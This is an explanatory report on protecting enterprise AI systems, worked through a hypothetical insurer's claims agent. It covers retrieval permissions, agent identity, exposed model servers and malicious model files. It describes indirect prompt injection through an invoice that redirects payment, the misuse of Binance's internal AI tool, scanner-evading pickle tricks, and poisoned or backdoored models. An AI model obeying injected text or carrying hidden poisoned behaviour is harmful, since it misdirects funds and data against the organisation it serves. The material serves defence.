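# How enterprises protect AI deployments: model posture, agent identity and retrieval permissions

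## What needs protecting, and how this differs from using AI for security work

Many organisations now use AI models in their everyday business, some to answer staff questions from internal documents and others to carry out tasks by calling other software. These systems hold confidential data and can act on it, so organisations have to secure them, much as they secure databases and payment systems. Securing AI means protecting an organisation's own models, agents, retrieval systems and AI use from attack, misuse and error. People often confuse it with AI for security operations, which means using AI to detect, investigate or respond to threats against any system. For example, a bank is securing AI when it checks whether an outsider could misuse its customer-service agent, but it is using AI for security operations when it buys an AI product to spot intruders in its network.

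For example, a hypothetical insurer has 2,000 staff and runs 40 agents, including a claims assistant that can search one million passages of company documents and call a payments service.

### One claims request, from question to reply

An agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) and calls tools or services until a task ends. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into six steps. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and its authors work for companies such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity vendor Okta. Its recommendations are still proposals, but its description of the loop is uncontroversial and fits the insurer's assistant.

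The loop starts when a claims handler asks the assistant to check whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe and, if it does, to pay the plumber's $1,800 invoice. Before the assistant does any work, the insurer has to establish who or what is asking (authentication) and decide what it may do (authorization). An outsider with a stolen staff login could ask the assistant for anything the real handler could. The request also contains a customer's personal details, which a handler in a hurry might paste into a public chatbot that the insurer has no contract with.

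Next, the assistant sends the model its context, which includes the handler's request, the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of any earlier steps. If an outside company hosts the model, all of this leaves the insurer's systems on every pass round the loop. Anyone who can edit the standing instructions or the tool descriptions can change how the assistant behaves for every handler.

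The model then returns text that names a tool and some inputs (here, a search for the policy's terms on water damage). The assistant, a fairly ordinary program wrapped around the model, makes the call. The model may choose the wrong tool or make up a policy number, but neither mistake causes harm until the assistant acts on it, so it is sensible to check the text before the assistant makes the call.

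In the fourth step, the assistant runs the search. Fetching relevant documents and adding them to a model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The insurer has split its documents into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector index is a data structure that finds passages whose numbers are close to those of the query, regardless of who is allowed to read them. Each original document has an access control list (ACL) of the people and groups allowed to read or change it. Unless the insurer also applies those lists when it searches the index, a question about water damage may bring back a fraud investigator's private notes on the same customer, even if nobody has broken into the system.

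The assistant adds the search results to the context and calls the model again. The context now includes the policy terms and the plumber's invoice, and the model outputs a payment request. To send that request, the assistant needs an access token, a usually short-lived credential that specifies what its holder may access. It also needs delegation, in which a person or system gives an agent limited authority to act on their behalf. Kasselman and colleagues want the user's identity preserved through this delegation, so that it can inform the authorization decision and appear in the audit trail. If the insurer instead gave the assistant one powerful account of its own, a junior handler could use the assistant to make payments that the payments service would reject if she requested them directly.

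Two more components may sit between the assistant and the payments service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for AI applications to discover and call external tools and data sources. A gateway is a service that requests to models or tools pass through, so that the insurer can apply policy and keep logs. Both also need protection, because a dishonest tool provider receives whatever the assistant sends it, and an intruder who controls the gateway may be able to read traffic from all 40 agents.

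Finally, the assistant tells the handler that the policy covers the pipe and that it has paid the plumber. The reply could disclose information the handler isn't allowed to see. It could also be wrong about the cover, and the handler might repeat the error to the customer. The insurer will want a record of the whole run in case of a dispute, and the customer data in that record also needs protecting.

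### Why the text an agent reads can redirect it

The insurer presumably had a payments program long before it had an assistant. That program read an invoice number, a payee and an amount from fixed fields, compared the amount with a limit, and paid or refused. An invoice could contain false figures, but, bugs aside, no sentence in it could make the program do anything its programmer had not written into it.

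The claims assistant has no such list of branches. Its next action depends on how the model responds to the text in its context, which includes the developers' instructions, the handler's request and the plumber's invoice. Models have no fully reliable way to distinguish the insurer's instructions from text in a document.

Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input, often inside a document or message, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose the uploaded invoice contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to pay a different account. If the model follows that instruction, the assistant requests the payment and every ordinary check succeeds, because the handler logged in properly, the assistant's token is valid, and the payments service permits the assistant to make payments. The attacker has misused access that the insurer granted on purpose,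 without stealing a password. An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model and indirect when it arrives in material that the agent fetches. An insurer should probably worry more about the indirect kind, since it constantly receives documents from strangers.

Kasselman and colleagues' rule is that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials or to those its tools need, so that an attacker who manipulates the model cannot get it to reveal them. The rule is sound, but it only prevents token theft. In the invoice example, the assistant can keep its token away from the model and still send the money to the wrong account, because the model can request the payment without seeing the token.

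So the harm an injected line can do depends a good deal on what the assistant is allowed to do. Least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. If the token allowed payments only on this claim, up to $1,800, to a payee the insurer had already verified, the injected line could redirect very little.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody can fully list its tasks beforehand. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They offer no answer, because the paper's purpose was to collect comments for a planned demonstration project. They also ask which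 controls help to prevent prompt injection and, separately, which ones limit the damage after an injection has succeeded. The second question would matter much less if there were a reliable way to prevent injection. The planned project excludes RAG, so the insurer would have to look elsewhere for help with its million passages.

Gartner (2026), a business and technology research firm, predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weaknesses in access control and prompt injection. Its announcement gives no data behind the forecast, so the number deserves little weight. Pairing the two does make sense, because an injection supplies the hostile instruction and loose access control increases the harm the agent can do by following it.

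### Two kinds of work, with different owners and measures

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) offers the most useful breakdown of this area. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary catalogue of security outcomes, to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, has three focus areas: Secure, Defend and Thwart. NIST's presentation slides describe these as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI. Thwart concerns attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing fraudulent emails. The claims assistant belongs under Secure, and an AI product that looks for intruders belongs under Defend.

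The December text was an early version. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and the consultancy Tevora expected it that summer (*AI Meets NIST CSF 2.0*). The detailed guidance may well have changed since.

For the insurer, the difference between Secure and Defend comes out roughly as follows.

| | Securing AI | AI for security operations |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The 40 agents, their models, the document index, and the data and payments within their reach | Everything the insurer runs, including laptops, email and customer accounts |
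| Typical controls | Agent identities, narrow permissions, document access checks, gateways, tests with hostile documents | Threat detection and analysis, alert triage, automated incident response |
| Who owns the work | The team behind each agent, together with the identity, data and security teams | The security operations team |
| Signs of success | Few agents with access they do not need; hostile test documents that trigger no payments; quick removal of an agent's access | Threats caught, false alarms avoided, time taken to detect and contain an attack |

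Divided ownership is likely to cause the most trouble in practice. For example, a claims department may want an assistant, while the identity team issues its tokens and someone else decides who may read which document. The security operations team may see none of this unless someone sends it the logs. Even close network monitoring may not show what a company's agents are allowed to do. These gaps are one reason to track posture, which is the current state of a system's components, settings, exposure and access rights, judged against a policy.

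Success in using AI for security work also does not show that the AI itself is well protected. According to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance used more than 100 AI models to help block $10.53 billion in risky funds and stop 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. These are the company's own figures, as the headline of The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* indicates. Even if they are accurate, they measure protection against scams and fraud, not whether an intruder could misuse the AI tools that Binance's own engineers worked with, which turned out to matter a great deal in October.

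Gartner defines the market for securing AI by the products that companies buy. It expects this market to reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027, and describes it as software that helps organisations use AI safely, responsibly and in line with regulations. That is wider than NIST's Secure area in one respect, since responsible use and legal compliance go beyond security. Gartner names four categories of product: AI application security, AI usage control, AI governance platforms and AI gateways. The definition is still a little vague, because nearly half of the spending falls into a fifth category labelled "other". A definition based on products also tends to miss security work that requires no purchase, such as the insurer removing a payment permission that an agent never needed.

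### When the security tool is itself an AI deployment

When a security team uses an AI agent, the agent does security work and also needs protecting itself. Suppose one of the insurer's 40 agents sorts security alerts. It reads system logs and suspicious emails reported by staff, looks up the employees concerned, closes false alarms and can lock an account that appears to have been taken over. This agent is a security tool, but it is built like the claims assistant, with a model, a context, a set of tools and tokens for using them.

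The alert agent is arguably in a worse position than the claims assistant. Its job is to read material that attackers wrote, whereas most of the documents that reach the claims assistant come from honest customers. An injected instruction in a reported email might lead it to close a genuine alert or lock the accounts of the people responding to an attack. It also needs broad access to do its job, including access to logs and alerts from which a reader could learn where the organisation is weak. Booth and colleagues, who include security agents among their possible use cases, note that these agents draw data from many connected systems "with an elevated risk due to the sensitivity of security data".

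NIST's scheme allows for this. A NIST announcement shows Secure, Defend and Thwart as overlapping circles, and the lawyers Farmer and Abutouq, in *Cyber AI Profiles*, interpret the Defend area as covering both the benefits of defensive AI and the difficulties it creates, with human oversight among the remedies. For the insurer, this means two separate assessments of the alert agent. The security operations team can report how many real threats the agent catches. Someone, preferably outside that team, also has to check what the agent can access and whether a hostile email can manipulate it. A high catch rate is no evidence that the agent is secure, and it may even tempt the team to give the agent more authority before anyone has checked.

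### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance with the help of one of the exchange's own AI tools. According to Binance's initial findings, published on 3 November and reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, the intrusion began in June and passed through several engineers' computers. On 20 October the attackers used a computer they already controlled and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the wallets that store and trade the exchange's cryptocurrency. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes five months of preparation and reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

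Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, calls the internal tool "hijacked", but the article's headline attributes the theft to employees' "vibe coding", the habit of having AI write software from plain-language requests. The body of the article only weakly supports the headline. In June an employee looking for an AI coding tool ended up with malicious software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. That episode was more about what staff download than about AI. The internal tool is the better reason to count the theft as a case about securing AI, because it was Binance's own deployment and it helped the intruders get further into the company.

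In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that only the tool was new. Every other step in the attack was of a familiar type, and "none of it required a model". In Segal's view, security experts have spent years asking what attackers might do with AI, but have rarely asked what attackers might do with the AI that their targets already run. Segal called the theft the first large incident to bring that question into the public record. Segal was not part of the investigation, but the argument fits the sequence of events that Binance published. It also does little to promote Cybore's product, which watches for suspicious activity on video calls. Even if only the tool was new, that doesn't show how much it contributed, and the attackers might have reached the same two developers without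 it.

Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a second-hand report, reports Yi He as saying that the theft may be linked to overly broad access granted during the rollout of internal AI tools. It adds that investigators had not yet established the final technical cause. The two reports differ slightly on whether the employees' or the tools' access was too wide. Neither establishes whether the attackers misdirected the AI tool through prompt injection or simply used it with the rights of the engineer whose computer they controlled, so the theft is not a proven case of prompt injection.

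Binance's remedies include both using AI for security and securing AI itself. In its November report, the company promised to invest more in AI-enabled detection, which might catch the next misuse of an internal tool but would not reduce what that tool can access. Yi He announced a change three weeks later that does limit access. Staff will see only the information their jobs require, and three outside security companies will carry out audits.

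## Finding deployed AI systems and checking their configuration and components

An organisation can limit what an AI tool can access only if it knows the tool exists. AI security posture management is the routine for finding AI systems and keeping them within policy. The insurer searches for every AI system it runs, records each one, compares its settings with the company's rules, and vets models and other components before they go live. It repeats these steps because staff add and change systems all the time.

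Vendors sell this routine as a product. For example, the documentation for Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* describes a tool that lists models, agents and endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) across three large clouds and any online applications the customer has connected. The tool also looks for agents with too much access and tracks the software packages that AI projects depend on. The documentation gives no figures for how many systems the tool finds or misses, and such a tool is unlikely to list systems in an account that nobody has linked to it.

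### Where to look, and what each search misses

Cloud accounts are the natural place to start. Security staff can query the cloud provider's management interface for model endpoints, vector indexes, machines with graphics processors, and the identities they run under. The results come quickly and are fairly complete for linked accounts, but they omit laptops and any unlinked account that a department opened on a company credit card. A model running inside an ordinary rented machine may also look like any other program.

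Code repositories reveal some systems before anyone deploys them. A search for model libraries, AI providers' web addresses, MCP settings and files of standing instructions should find most of what the insurer's own programmers build. It will also find abandoned experiments, since code in a repository may never have run. It misses ready-made products the insurer buys and agents that claims staff build in a drag-and-drop tool.

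If 300 staff computers contact a public chatbot in a week, the insurer's network logs will show the connections but not what staff used the chatbot for. An AI feature inside the company's existing email software is harder to spot, because it may use the same addresses as the rest of that software. Phones and home connections bypass the logs altogether. A model that runs entirely on one machine may produce no network traffic once an employee has downloaded it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless someone changes a setting.

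Records of third-party app grants fill part of this gap. When an employee clicks "allow" to let an outside note-taking service read her calendar and mailbox, the insurer's login system records the grant. These grants deserve more attention than visits to a chatbot because the outside service keeps its access after the employee has forgotten about it. The records omit services to which staff upload files by hand, and they rarely show whether an app uses AI.

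Suppose the insurer finds 22 of its 40 agents through its cloud accounts, nine more through its repositories, four through network logs and three through app grants. It finds the last two only by asking the heads of department what their staff use. One runs on a computer under a desk, and the other is part of a claims product the insurer bought. Asking people is slow and depends on their candour, but the four searches would have missed both agents.

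### What to write down about each system

If a model provider announces a flaw in one version, the security team needs to know which agents use that version, what those agents can do and whom to call, so a list of 40 names is of little use. The insurer's record for the claims assistant might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of claims operations; the claims software team handles faults |
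| Purpose | Answer handlers' questions about cover and request payment of repair invoices |
| Models and versions | A language model hosted by an outside provider, fixed to its September 2026 release; an embedding model, version 1.2, downloaded from a public hub |
| Data | One million passages from policies, claims files and letters, including personal and some medical details |
| Tools | Document search (read only); policy system (read only); payments service (can request payments) |
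| Identity | Its own service account, acting for the handler who is logged in |
| Exposure | Accepts connections from the staff network only; sends its context to the model provider; reads invoices and emails from outsiders |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |

The embedding model is the smaller model that converts each passage into numbers for the vector index. It is easy to forget because handlers never use it directly, but it was downloaded from the internet and determines which passages the assistant receives. The exposure line also covers more than network access. The assistant has no public address, but an indirect prompt injection can still reach it in an invoice.

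Enterprises can keep their agent records accurate by refusing credentials to any agent whose record is missing or out of date.

### Checking the settings

Once it has the inventory, the insurer can compare each system's settings with company policy. To check for public endpoints, it lists every address at which a model, index or tool accepts requests, then tries to connect from outside the company without logging in. This test is worth running even when the settings look correct, because a forgotten rule elsewhere may allow access.

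Stored keys turn up in code, configuration files and programmers' notebooks. In an AI system, a search for them should also cover the standing instructions and tool descriptions, because everything in those goes to the model. Kasselman and colleagues hold that credentials must never reach the model.

The insurer checks that it logs each model call and tool call along with the person who made the request, and that only a few people can read the logs. It also checks the network routes to see where the assistant's machine can send data. The claims assistant needs to reach its model provider, the index, the policy system and the payments service. If it can also reach any address on the internet, an injected instruction could cause the assistant to send a customer's file to an outside address.

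Excessive roles are the most tedious to deal with. Reviewers usually compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used over a period such as 90 days, then review the unused ones. Some of these are still necessary, for example for a job that runs once a year, so someone who knows the work has to decide which ones to remove.

### How many AI servers are open to strangers

Researchers have measured public exposure more thoroughly than the other four faults because they can do it from outside. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for page titles, port numbers and other signs of 15 programs for running or using language models. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. The number of separate AI deployments is probably much smaller, because the total includes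 24,531 copies of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and 6,206 services under one domain name that shared two internet addresses.

A publicly reachable server may still require a password, so Hou and colleagues sent requests without credentials to a sample of servers for most of the programs. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 responded, 289 listed their installed models and 220 generated text. Of 381 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install alongside Ollama, only two responded. The difference suggests that a program's defaults matter more than the diligence of the people who install it.

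SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with the internet-scanning firm Censys and counted a cumulative total of 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these hosts, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. More than half were on telecom networks, a category that includes home broadband, so many presumably belong to hobbyists rather than companies like the insurer.

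About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which in Ollama means only that a model can request a tool. A separate program has to carry out the request, and the scan could not detect whether one existed. SentinelLABS's inference that these hosts can execute code and reach other systems is therefore too strong, and the real share of exposed hosts with working tools is probably lower.

MCP servers are a more direct test because their whole purpose is to offer tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard method of issuing limited access tokens. Some servers may not need a login, such as one that looks up public weather data. But when the researchers examined a random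 sample of the open servers, they found one that exposed real sensitive information.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 91.8% of 414 tested MCP servers had no OAuth, though servers without OAuth may still authenticate users with fixed tokens or keys. Counted the same way, about 70% of servers in the larger study had no OAuth. The difference between the two figures probably comes from how each team found its servers. A more alarming finding in *Exposed by Design* is that hundreds of servers let anyone run commands on the machine without logging in. The paper also found that 41.6% of the servers turned over within three days, so an insurer that scans its own addresses once a quarter could easily miss a server that was open for a week.

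None of these studies estimates what share of companies has an exposed server, and SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure it scanned as anonymous. The studies show how easily an outsider can find an exposed server, and the insurer can run the same searches on its own addresses in an afternoon.

### How three modest faults open a path to the documents

Suppose the claims team's developers set up a test copy of the assistant's search service and forgot to switch it off. Anyone on the internet can reach it without a password. It holds only 200 invented documents, so a scanner rates the fault as low severity.

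The test server also keeps a key to the company's cloud storage in its settings, as plain text. The scanner rates this as medium severity, on the assumption that only someone already inside the server can read the settings. The key belongs to a role that can read all one million passages, because a developer copied the live assistant's role to save time. The scanner rates the role's access as low severity, since the role cannot change or delete anything.

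The test server has a diagnostics page that displays its settings, including the key. A stranger who finds the server can open that page, copy the key and download the insurer's claims files directly from the storage service, which accepts a valid key from any address unless the customer restricts it. This doesn't require fooling the model, and nothing unusual would appear in the live assistant's logs.

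It makes more sense to first repair the findings that together form a route from an outsider to something valuable than to work through all findings in order of severity. A team working through 60 findings by severity might take a month to reach these three. A badly outdated software library could rank above them because it is worse on its own, even if it is on a machine with no outside connection and no customer data. SentinelLABS similarly rates the combination of tool calling, weak authentication and network exposure as the most severe risk among the hosts it studied.

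Palo Alto Networks' documentation describes sorting by data sensitivity, which helps only if the tool checks what data the key gives access to. A tool that checked only the test server would find 200 invented documents and rank the server last.

Fixing any one of the three faults would block a new attacker. But the insurer should revoke the key first, because someone may already have copied it and could still use it after the server is switched off. Next, the insurer should switch off the server and check the storage logs for unexplained downloads. Fixing the role can wait a few days. If other services use the role, though, it may deserve priority over the rest of the list, since each of those services could start another attack path.

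### Why loading a model file can run a program

Good settings do not protect the insurer if it installs a malicious component. The embedding model, for example, reached the insurer as a file. A trained model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. The developer saves the weights to a file, and a program on the insurer's machine rebuilds the model from it. Some file formats contain only data, while others also contain instructions for rebuilding the model.

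Pickle belongs to the latter group. It is the built-in way to save objects in Python, the language most AI developers use. A pickle file is a list of small instructions that Python carries out in order. One instruction fetches a function by name, others supply its inputs, and another calls it. A legitimate file might call a function that turns stored bytes back into a table of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that passes commands to the operating system. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has used the model. Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011 (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*).

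Safetensors, which the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only data. A file contains the length of its header, then a header that gives each table's name and data type, and then the numbers themselves. The format cannot name a function, so the loader has nothing to call. The drawback, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), is that developers cannot save the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) in the same file. The insurer has to get the architecture's code from somewhere else, and the same danger remains if that source is untrusted.

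*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats that the main AI programming libraries recommend. The table combines the paper's findings with the safetensors layout.

| Format or setting | What the file holds | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Instructions and data | Yes, by design |
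| PyTorch's "weights only" setting | Pickle, but the loader accepts only a short list of functions | Meant to prevent it; the architecture comes separately |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of calculations, and weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras, with "safe mode" on | A text description of the layers, and weights | Meant to prevent it; researchers found several ways round |
| ONNX | A graph built from a limited set of operations | Unlikely |
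| Safetensors | Numbers and a short header | No |

The Keras row shows why the word "data" can mislead. Even a format that contains no instructions is dangerous if a file can make the loader fetch and call code chosen by the file's author. A Keras file describes its layers in JSON, a plain-text format, but the Keras loader read the names in that description and fetched the matching Python code. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a description that listed a Python function for running other programs as a layer, and Keras ran it. They found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, a similar tool, each of which let a file run arbitrary code. With older Keras files, the loader silently ignored the safe-mode setting. When the researchers reported this, Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, though the Keras developers later fixed the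 fault.

The simplest policy for the insurer is to accept only safetensors or a similarly limited format. How disruptive this would be depends on which models it uses. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined repositories on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. The later study covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the two figures don't show that pickle use fell from 45% to 9% in about a year. Newer models may use pickle less, but companies still download many old ones.

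PyTorch's restricted setting makes pickle files safer to load, but it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 had at least one model the setting would not load. Some libraries get around this by turning the restriction off, and the user may never notice.

### How many malicious files there are, and what scanners miss

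Counts of malicious models vary widely because they measure different things. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Hugging Face report that the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. They also cite a three-month study of the Hugging Face hub that found 91 malicious models. An "issue" in the larger count may be only an unusual function that a harmless model needs.

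Qin and colleagues give good reason to doubt the larger count as a measure of attacks. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 9,544 pickle files in their sample of popular new repositories "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that use an ordinary Python function that attackers also use. The researchers also inspected 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect the thousands of files labelled "safe" or "caution", and attackers may prefer obscure repositories, so the hub could be more dangerous than this sample.

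Of the five model hubs that Digregorio and colleagues reviewed, only Hugging Face documented active scanning of uploads. Most scanners compare the names of the functions a file uses with a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Qin and colleagues tested three such scanners on harmless files. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 files it scanned. Fickling flagged 99.6%. ModelScan flagged 4.2%, but it failed to scan about 30% of the test files.

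False alarms on this scale are a security problem. If one of 1,000 pickle files is malicious and PickleScan catches it, about 254 harmless files would also trigger an alarm at the rate in this test. After the first hundred false alarms, the insurer's reviewers will probably start to approve files without looking closely.

The scanners also missed real attacks. None of the three could scan seven files in which researchers had packed the pickle instructions in a place that the AI library checks but the scanner doesn't. Qin and colleagues then devised their own attack using Python's numbered register of functions, which lets a pickle file refer to a function by its number. Their file altered the register and then called a number, so the name of the dangerous function never appeared where a scanner would check for it. ModelScan scanned two versions of this attack and passed both. PickleScan flagged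 both, but only because it did not recognise the code that altered the register. In separate tests, Digregorio and colleagues found that files exploiting their Keras and Skops flaws could pass through Hugging Face's scanners undetected.

Newer tools check how a file uses a function. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. It passes suspicious steps to a language model, which judges whether they are a normal part of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, which would mean about seven false alarms in the example of 1,000 files. The team built both the scanner and the test set, so DITTO may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The language model also reads material from the file, so an attacker might try to hide instructions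 to the model there.

PickleBall, a tool from Kellas and colleagues, instead controls how a model loads. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced the model, works out which functions a harmless model from that library would need, and blocks everything else. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious files but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones, which an insurer can accept if it has other models to choose from.

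### What a signature proves

Scanning a file also cannot show whether it is the one the developer released, so developers can sign their models. The developer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs the hashes cryptographically. After downloading the model, the insurer recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signature. The OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, has published a common format for these signatures, and NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

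A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since a particular person or organisation signed them. An attacker can sign a hostile model under their own name and the signature will still be valid, so the insurer also needs to check who signed. The signing tool described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* has the user state the expected signer as part of the check.

Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature before every use, including when a developer uploads the model to a hub and when a customer selects it for deployment. If the insurer checked the signature only at download, it would not detect an intruder swapping the file on its own server a month later.

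None of this works for the claims assistant's main language model, because an outside provider hosts it and the insurer never receives a file. The insurer can pin the model to a named version if the provider allows that, but otherwise has to trust the provider. The ordinary software around the model, including any gateway, also needs vetting.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, much like the ingredients on a food packet. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the national cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a voluntary minimum list for AI systems. It has seven groups of entries:

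- the list itself, including its author, date and signature
- the system as a whole, including its components and how data moves between them
- each model, including its version, producer, hash, training method, licence and any earlier model it derives from
- the datasets, including their origin, sensitivity and licence
- the supporting software and hardware
- security measures and known vulnerabilities
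- measures of security and performance

CycloneDX, an international standard, is one of the machine-readable formats for listing an AI system's components. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) explains its use for AI. The sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes version 2.0 of a speech model and names version 0.9.0 of another model as its ancestor. If a company records this detail and later learns that the ancestor was tampered with, it can search its lists for every model descended from it, including those with different names.

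The insurer needs both a bill of materials and an inventory record. The bill lists what went into a system, while the record also gives the person responsible and what the system can do in this company. The G7 group considered adding an entry for how much an AI system can decide by itself, which would help show how harmful a compromise could be, but left it out. A bill for the claims assistant could therefore be complete by the G7's standard without making clear that the assistant can pay people.

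The list also contains only what its author knows and is willing to disclose. In its guidance, the G7 tells authors to write "unknown" if they cannot obtain a model file to compute its hash, as would be the case for the insurer's hosted model. The G7 also warns that a list is not enough without tools that compare it with published vulnerabilities. Many companies will not receive a list at all. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that few organisations use AI bills of materials, and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, competing formats and the manual work of keeping the lists current.

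### When the file is clean and the model is not

A file can pass all of these checks and still contain a model that behaves badly. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer to a particular question, then uploaded it under a name very close to the original developer's. The false answer was in the weights, so there was no malicious code for a scanner to find. Google (2023) argued that signing would expose this kind of attack, because the altered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. That holds if the customer checks the signer's name, but signing offers no protection from a developer who trained the model badly or maliciously and then signed it.

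OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether a model has been tampered with just by reading its weights. An attacker might train the insurer's embedding model to place a page of hostile instructions close to every question about payments, so that the assistant keeps retrieving it. The model file could still be in safetensors format, carry a valid signature and have a complete bill of materials.

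The insurer can test for this by running several hundred typical questions through the model and checking which passages come back. Such tests catch crude tampering but are unlikely to catch a model that misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears, because the testers would have to guess the phrase. Because vetting cannot remove this risk, the insurer also has to limit what the assistant could do if its model were compromised.

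## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

The payments service can restrict the claims assistant only if it can distinguish the assistant from the insurer's 39 other agents and from an intruder's program posing as it. The insurer therefore gives each agent its own identity, much as it gives each employee a login. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues describe how to do this with an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) built from existing standards. AIMS is a set of functions rather than a product. It starts with an identifier, then adds a credential, a way to issue and renew it (provisioning), and authentication. Authorization and monitoring build on these.

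An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group on identity for workloads (running pieces of software, such as a web server or a nightly payroll job) has adopted the draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, so details of the July 2026 text by Kasselman and colleagues may still change. That text is now archived, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it.

### Naming the claims assistant

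The insurer first registers the assistant under a name. In AIMS, each agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier, named after the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments working group. The identifier is formatted like a web address and is unique within a trust domain, which is roughly the set of systems that rely on the same identity service. Identifiers from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used scheme, also count as WIMSE identifiers. The assistant's SPIFFE identifier might consist of the prefix "spiffe", the insurer's trust domain and the path "claims/assistant".

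The identifier has to stay the same for as long as the identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it. A descriptive path is therefore slightly risky. If the assistant moves to the customer service department, the insurer must either keep a misleading name or break the link to the assistant's old records. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory IETF draft for platforms that host many agents, recommends a meaningless string that the platform never reuses. A readable name goes in a separate field, which the platform can change.

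### Proving that the name belongs to the caller

An identifier is not secret, so any program can pretend to be the claims assistant. The credential ties the identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys. It is a short document, signed by the insurer's identity service, that contains the assistant's identifier, its public key and an expiry time. The assistant signs data with the matching private key, which it does not share, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one.

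When the assistant calls the payments service, it presents this credential and signs something new with its private key. The payments service checks that the identity service signed the credential, then checks the assistant's signature against the public key in the credential. An intruder who has copied only the credential fails the second check.

One SPIFFE format is a bearer credential, which isn't tied to a key and works for anyone who holds it. Kasselman and colleagues let each organisation choose its format, but an assistant that can request payments should have a credential tied to a key.

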